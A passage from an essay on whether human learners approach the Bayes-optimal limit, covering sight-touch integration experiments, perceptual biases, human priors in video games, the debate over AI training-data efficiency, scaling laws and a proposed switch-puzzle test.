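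Chollet thinks smart people are fairly close to the upper limit. To check this, researchers have to compare people with the Bayes-optimal solution, which they can calculate exactly only for fairly simple tasks.

### Judging size by sight and touch

One such task is judging the size of an object while looking at it and feeling it. Each sense gives a slightly wrong estimate. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best combined estimate is an average that weights each sense in inverse proportion to its average squared error. If touch is typically wrong by 2 mm and sight by 1 mm, sight should get four times as much weight as touch. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 0.89 mm, slightly better than sight alone.

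*Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* cites several experiments in which people came very close to following this rule, including a 2002 one by Ernst and Banks. In that experiment, four people judged which of two ridges, each about 55 mm high, was taller. They saw each ridge as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it through devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger.

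Ernst and Banks first tested each sense alone. People using touch were right 84 percent of the time when heights differed by about 8.5 percent. Using sight, they reached the same accuracy at a difference of 4 percent when the picture was clear, but needed 20 percent when the dots were very noisy. Based on these figures, the rule gives sight a weight of about 82 percent for the clear picture and 15 percent for the noisiest one.

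To measure the weights people used, Ernst and Banks made the seen and felt heights of a ridge differ by up to 6 mm. None of the participants noticed the difference. The weights they used were close to the predicted ones, even though the noise changed at random from trial to trial and each ridge was present for only a second.

*Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (Allen and Goldreich, 2026) reports a similar result for touch alone. Participants held a disk between thumb and index finger and judged its size by combining the distance between the fingers with the way the disk's edge pressed into the skin.

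People can therefore make nearly the best possible use of some noisy signals. But the signals may be poor, and measuring the ridges with a ruler would have been more accurate. The participants had also been combining sight and touch since infancy, so the experiments tested how well they used an existing skill, while Chollet's claim is about how efficiently people acquire new ones.

### How much a bias costs

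*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviews eight kinds of perceptual task and cites reports of suboptimal performance in nearly all of them. In one experiment, 17 people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. In 57 of 68 sessions, they gave one answer significantly more often than the other. Averaging over a group can hide such biases, because one person's preference for "clockwise" cancels another's for "counterclockwise". People also tend to repeat their previous answer, even when the last pattern provides no information about the next.

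A bias can be statistically significant without lowering accuracy much. Suppose an observer would be right 84 percent of the time without bias, but a bias leads her to answer "clockwise" 56 percent of the time. A session of 480 trials will usually be enough to detect the bias, but if her errors are normally distributed, she will still be right about 83 percent of the time. So people can have many biases and still perform close to the optimal level.

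What counts as optimal also depends on the prior and the loss that researchers attribute to people. For example, some people may feel that reporting a faint signal that isn't there amounts to lying, so they say "yes" only when fairly sure. This is suboptimal if all errors count equally, but may be optimal by their own standards. Rahnev and Denison conclude that general statements about whether perception is optimal are meaningless. One can still ask how much better the best possible observer would do under a stated prior and loss. The size of that difference matters more than whether any bias exists when asking if intelligence has an upper limit.

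### A video game without familiar cues

In everyday learning, people rely on a great deal of knowledge about the world. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps in a game where the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They did not tell players the goal. They also made versions that looked or handled differently but had the same underlying structure and shortest solution, and recruited 120 new players for each.

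| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Whole game turned on its side | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Background textures disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders disguised, and no two look alike | 7.6 |
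| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| All these visual cues about objects masked | 20 |

In the hardest version of the game, players died about 40 times on average, compared with three in the original. So many quit that the researchers more than doubled the pay. Familiar visual cues made people about eleven times as fast at this game, and perhaps more if those who quit would have been slower than those who finished.

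As a check, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game to a learning program that started without such knowledge. Disguising the objects, platforms and ladders did not significantly affect its performance. It slowed down only when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, and then it took nearly twice as long. This is probably because its type of neural network has a built-in tendency to treat similar images alike.

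The slowdown shows that a person's speed at a new game is a poor measure of learning ability, because the person already knew much of the solution before the game began. Chollet's formula counts this knowledge in its denominator for the same reason. The slowdown doesn't show that people learn inefficiently, because a Bayes-optimal learner that expected keys to open doors would also slow down if the keys looked like spikes.

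Prior knowledge of objects also doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between people and that program. People took roughly 3,000 actions a minute in the smaller game, so 20 minutes would be about 60,000 actions. The program needed about 4 million to finish the smaller game, which was easier. The comparison is rough, and even in the hardest version people knew about gravity and the arrow keys and could expect a game to have a goal.

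Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### The dispute over training data

Two essays from 2026 disagree about how far AI systems fall short of people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million times as many. He doubts that models have become much more efficient at learning in recent years, and attributes most of their progress to more and better data.

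*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the website LessWrong, attributes most of this difference to unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move, while a neural network often starts with random settings. Patel accepts that this experience counts but estimates that Waymo and Tesla still needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data to train their cars.

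Children also learn from much more than words. According to an estimate in the LessWrong essay, by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the text used to train a leading open model contains. But Patel points out that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This seems a strong reason to doubt that the amount of sensory data explains the gap.

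Evolution may have given people a head start. Patel objects that the genome is far too small to store a trained network. Its three billion base pairs hold less than a gigabyte of information, while a leading model takes up terabytes. But a short program can specify a very good learner, and both essays allow that evolution may have found efficient settings for the brain, or innate drives such as curiosity that direct a child's attention to useful experiences.

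The ratio of a million also compares learners that have learned different things. A leading model has learned about more languages, laws, diseases and programming tools than any person could, so some of its extra data went into knowledge that no single person has. A fair comparison would hold the level of skill fixed, as Chollet recommends.

Machines have mixed results when they must learn from little experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes EfficientZero V2, a program that starts from scratch, builds its own model of a game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play, the program beat the standard human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. On Private Eye, however, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people. A reader of the essay cites another program that learned similar games almost as efficiently as people, after its developers built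 in human-like ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals. This result fits what Dubey and colleagues found when they took such knowledge away from people.

### What a larger model could save

The LessWrong essay also argues that people need less data because their brains are larger than today's models. Larger models usually need less data to reach the same loss. A brain has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumored number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in Claude Mythos, though nobody knows how many parameters one synapse is equivalent to.

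Patel replies that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. His argument uses a scaling law from the 2022 Chinchilla study:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. If developers divide a fixed amount of computing optimally between *N* and *D*, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. For an infinitely large model the size term is zero, so the data term can be 1.82 times as large without raising the total loss. Because the data term changes slowly with *D*, this reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

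This factor holds only for training methods that follow the formula. Kim, Kotha and colleagues looked for better methods for when data are scarce but computing power isn't, in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They used 200 million tokens of web text, about as many as Patel's estimate for a person. With standard methods, making models larger soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because the larger models were fitting accidental details of the training text.

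Penalizing large parameter values up to 30 times more strongly than usual solved this problem. Models then kept improving as they got larger, and Kim and colleagues estimated that an infinitely large one would reach a loss of 3.43. But averaging the predictions of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss, so the estimate of 3.43 was a limit on only one way of using the data.

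Kim and colleagues estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination of methods, a figure that relies on extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models. They also tested the approach on models that already had basic training and needed to learn more mathematics. Averaging several models trained on 4 billion tokens beat standard training on 73 billion, which they put at a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of the extra computing is needed only during training, since a single model trained to imitate eight others retained 83 percent of the improvement.

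These gains show that standard training was well below the limit, because a better learner got more out of the same text. They don't show how much further improvement is possible. A factor of five, or even 17, is small compared with the difference Patel describes.

### Efficient learners from inefficient training

Patel's argument about later learning is harder to dismiss as an unfair comparison. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while developers need at least hundreds of experts to produce examples and grading rules for each skill they want a model to have. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests the opposite, noting that a model can correctly use unfamiliar software after reading its documentation once.

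Both may be right, because models learn in two ways. Training changes a model's parameters a little at a time and usually takes many examples. *In-context learning* uses information in the model's current input without changing its parameters, and a single example may be enough.

*Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) compares ordinary neural networks, which can learn many kinds of task but need a lot of data, with networks that have already trained on many related tasks. The earlier training lets these networks learn new tasks of the same kind from few examples, but they are limited to that kind.

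Coin flips illustrate why this happens. Suppose we train a network to predict the next flip in millions of short sequences, each from a different coin, with every probability of heads equally likely. Laplace's rule is the best forecaster for such coins, so successful training brings the network close to it. The network would learn nearly as much from ten flips of a new coin as any possible mind could, but it would be extremely inefficient if we also counted the millions of sequences it needed in training.

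It is much harder to say how close language models come to the Bayesian answer on ordinary tasks, because nobody can write down the prior they learned from trillions of tokens. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that language models can learn some new things quickly, although the model may have been trained on similar games.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in the comments on the LessWrong essay that no existing general learning program could learn to drive as well as a person from 30 hours of practice, even if it had first spent the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. If one could, he reasons, somebody would have built self-driving cars this way. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are missing, but sees a 60 percent chance that a vastly larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about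 two years of varied driving. That would be less total experience than a teenager has had, but far more driving.

### Whether people are near the limit

There is good evidence that people are nearly optimal at some small perceptual judgments, such as estimating the height of a ridge. The evidence is weaker for decisions about what to explore. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on gwern.net, notes that the freedom to choose what to learn about could in theory explain the entire gap between children and models. But it reports nothing very impressive in what children actually choose, and describes their exploration as far from the Bayesian optimum.

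The claim that people are close to the optimal learner is untested for skills that take years to learn, such as a language or a trade. Nobody knows how little experience the best possible learner would need, or how to describe everything a person already knows at the start. Being far ahead of machines doesn't show that people are near the optimum. If people need a hundred-thousandth of the data that a language model needs, the best possible learner could still need only a hundredth of what people need.

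Real skills could more easily refute the claim that people are close to the optimal learner than confirm it. If a machine learned a language from a tenth of the words a child hears, without starting with more relevant knowledge, then people need at least ten times as many words as the optimal learner. The lack of such a machine wouldn't confirm the claim, because our machines may just be poor learners.

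A better test would use gradually larger problems for which researchers can calculate the optimum. For example, they could tell people that three of ten switches control a light, which is on whenever an odd number of those three are up. There are 120 possible sets of three, so a person needs to try at least seven settings of the switches to be sure of finding the right set. With 100 switches there are 161,700 sets, but the minimum rises only to 18. Because everyone would know the rule in advance, experience with real switches would give little advantage.

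Researchers could count how many settings people and language models need, and repeat the test with paper and unlimited time. Researchers would also need problems where the learner has to discover what kind of rule applies, since this is a large part of learning outside the laboratory. Participants could first solve many puzzles from the same source so that they start with similar priors.

If people stayed close to the minimum as the problems grew, Chollet's claim would have much stronger support. If they needed nine settings for ten switches but several hundred for 100, they would be near the limit only on problems small enough to hold in their heads, as Towell argues. If giving them paper and time removed this shortfall, it would come from memory and speed, which Chollet doesn't count as intelligence.
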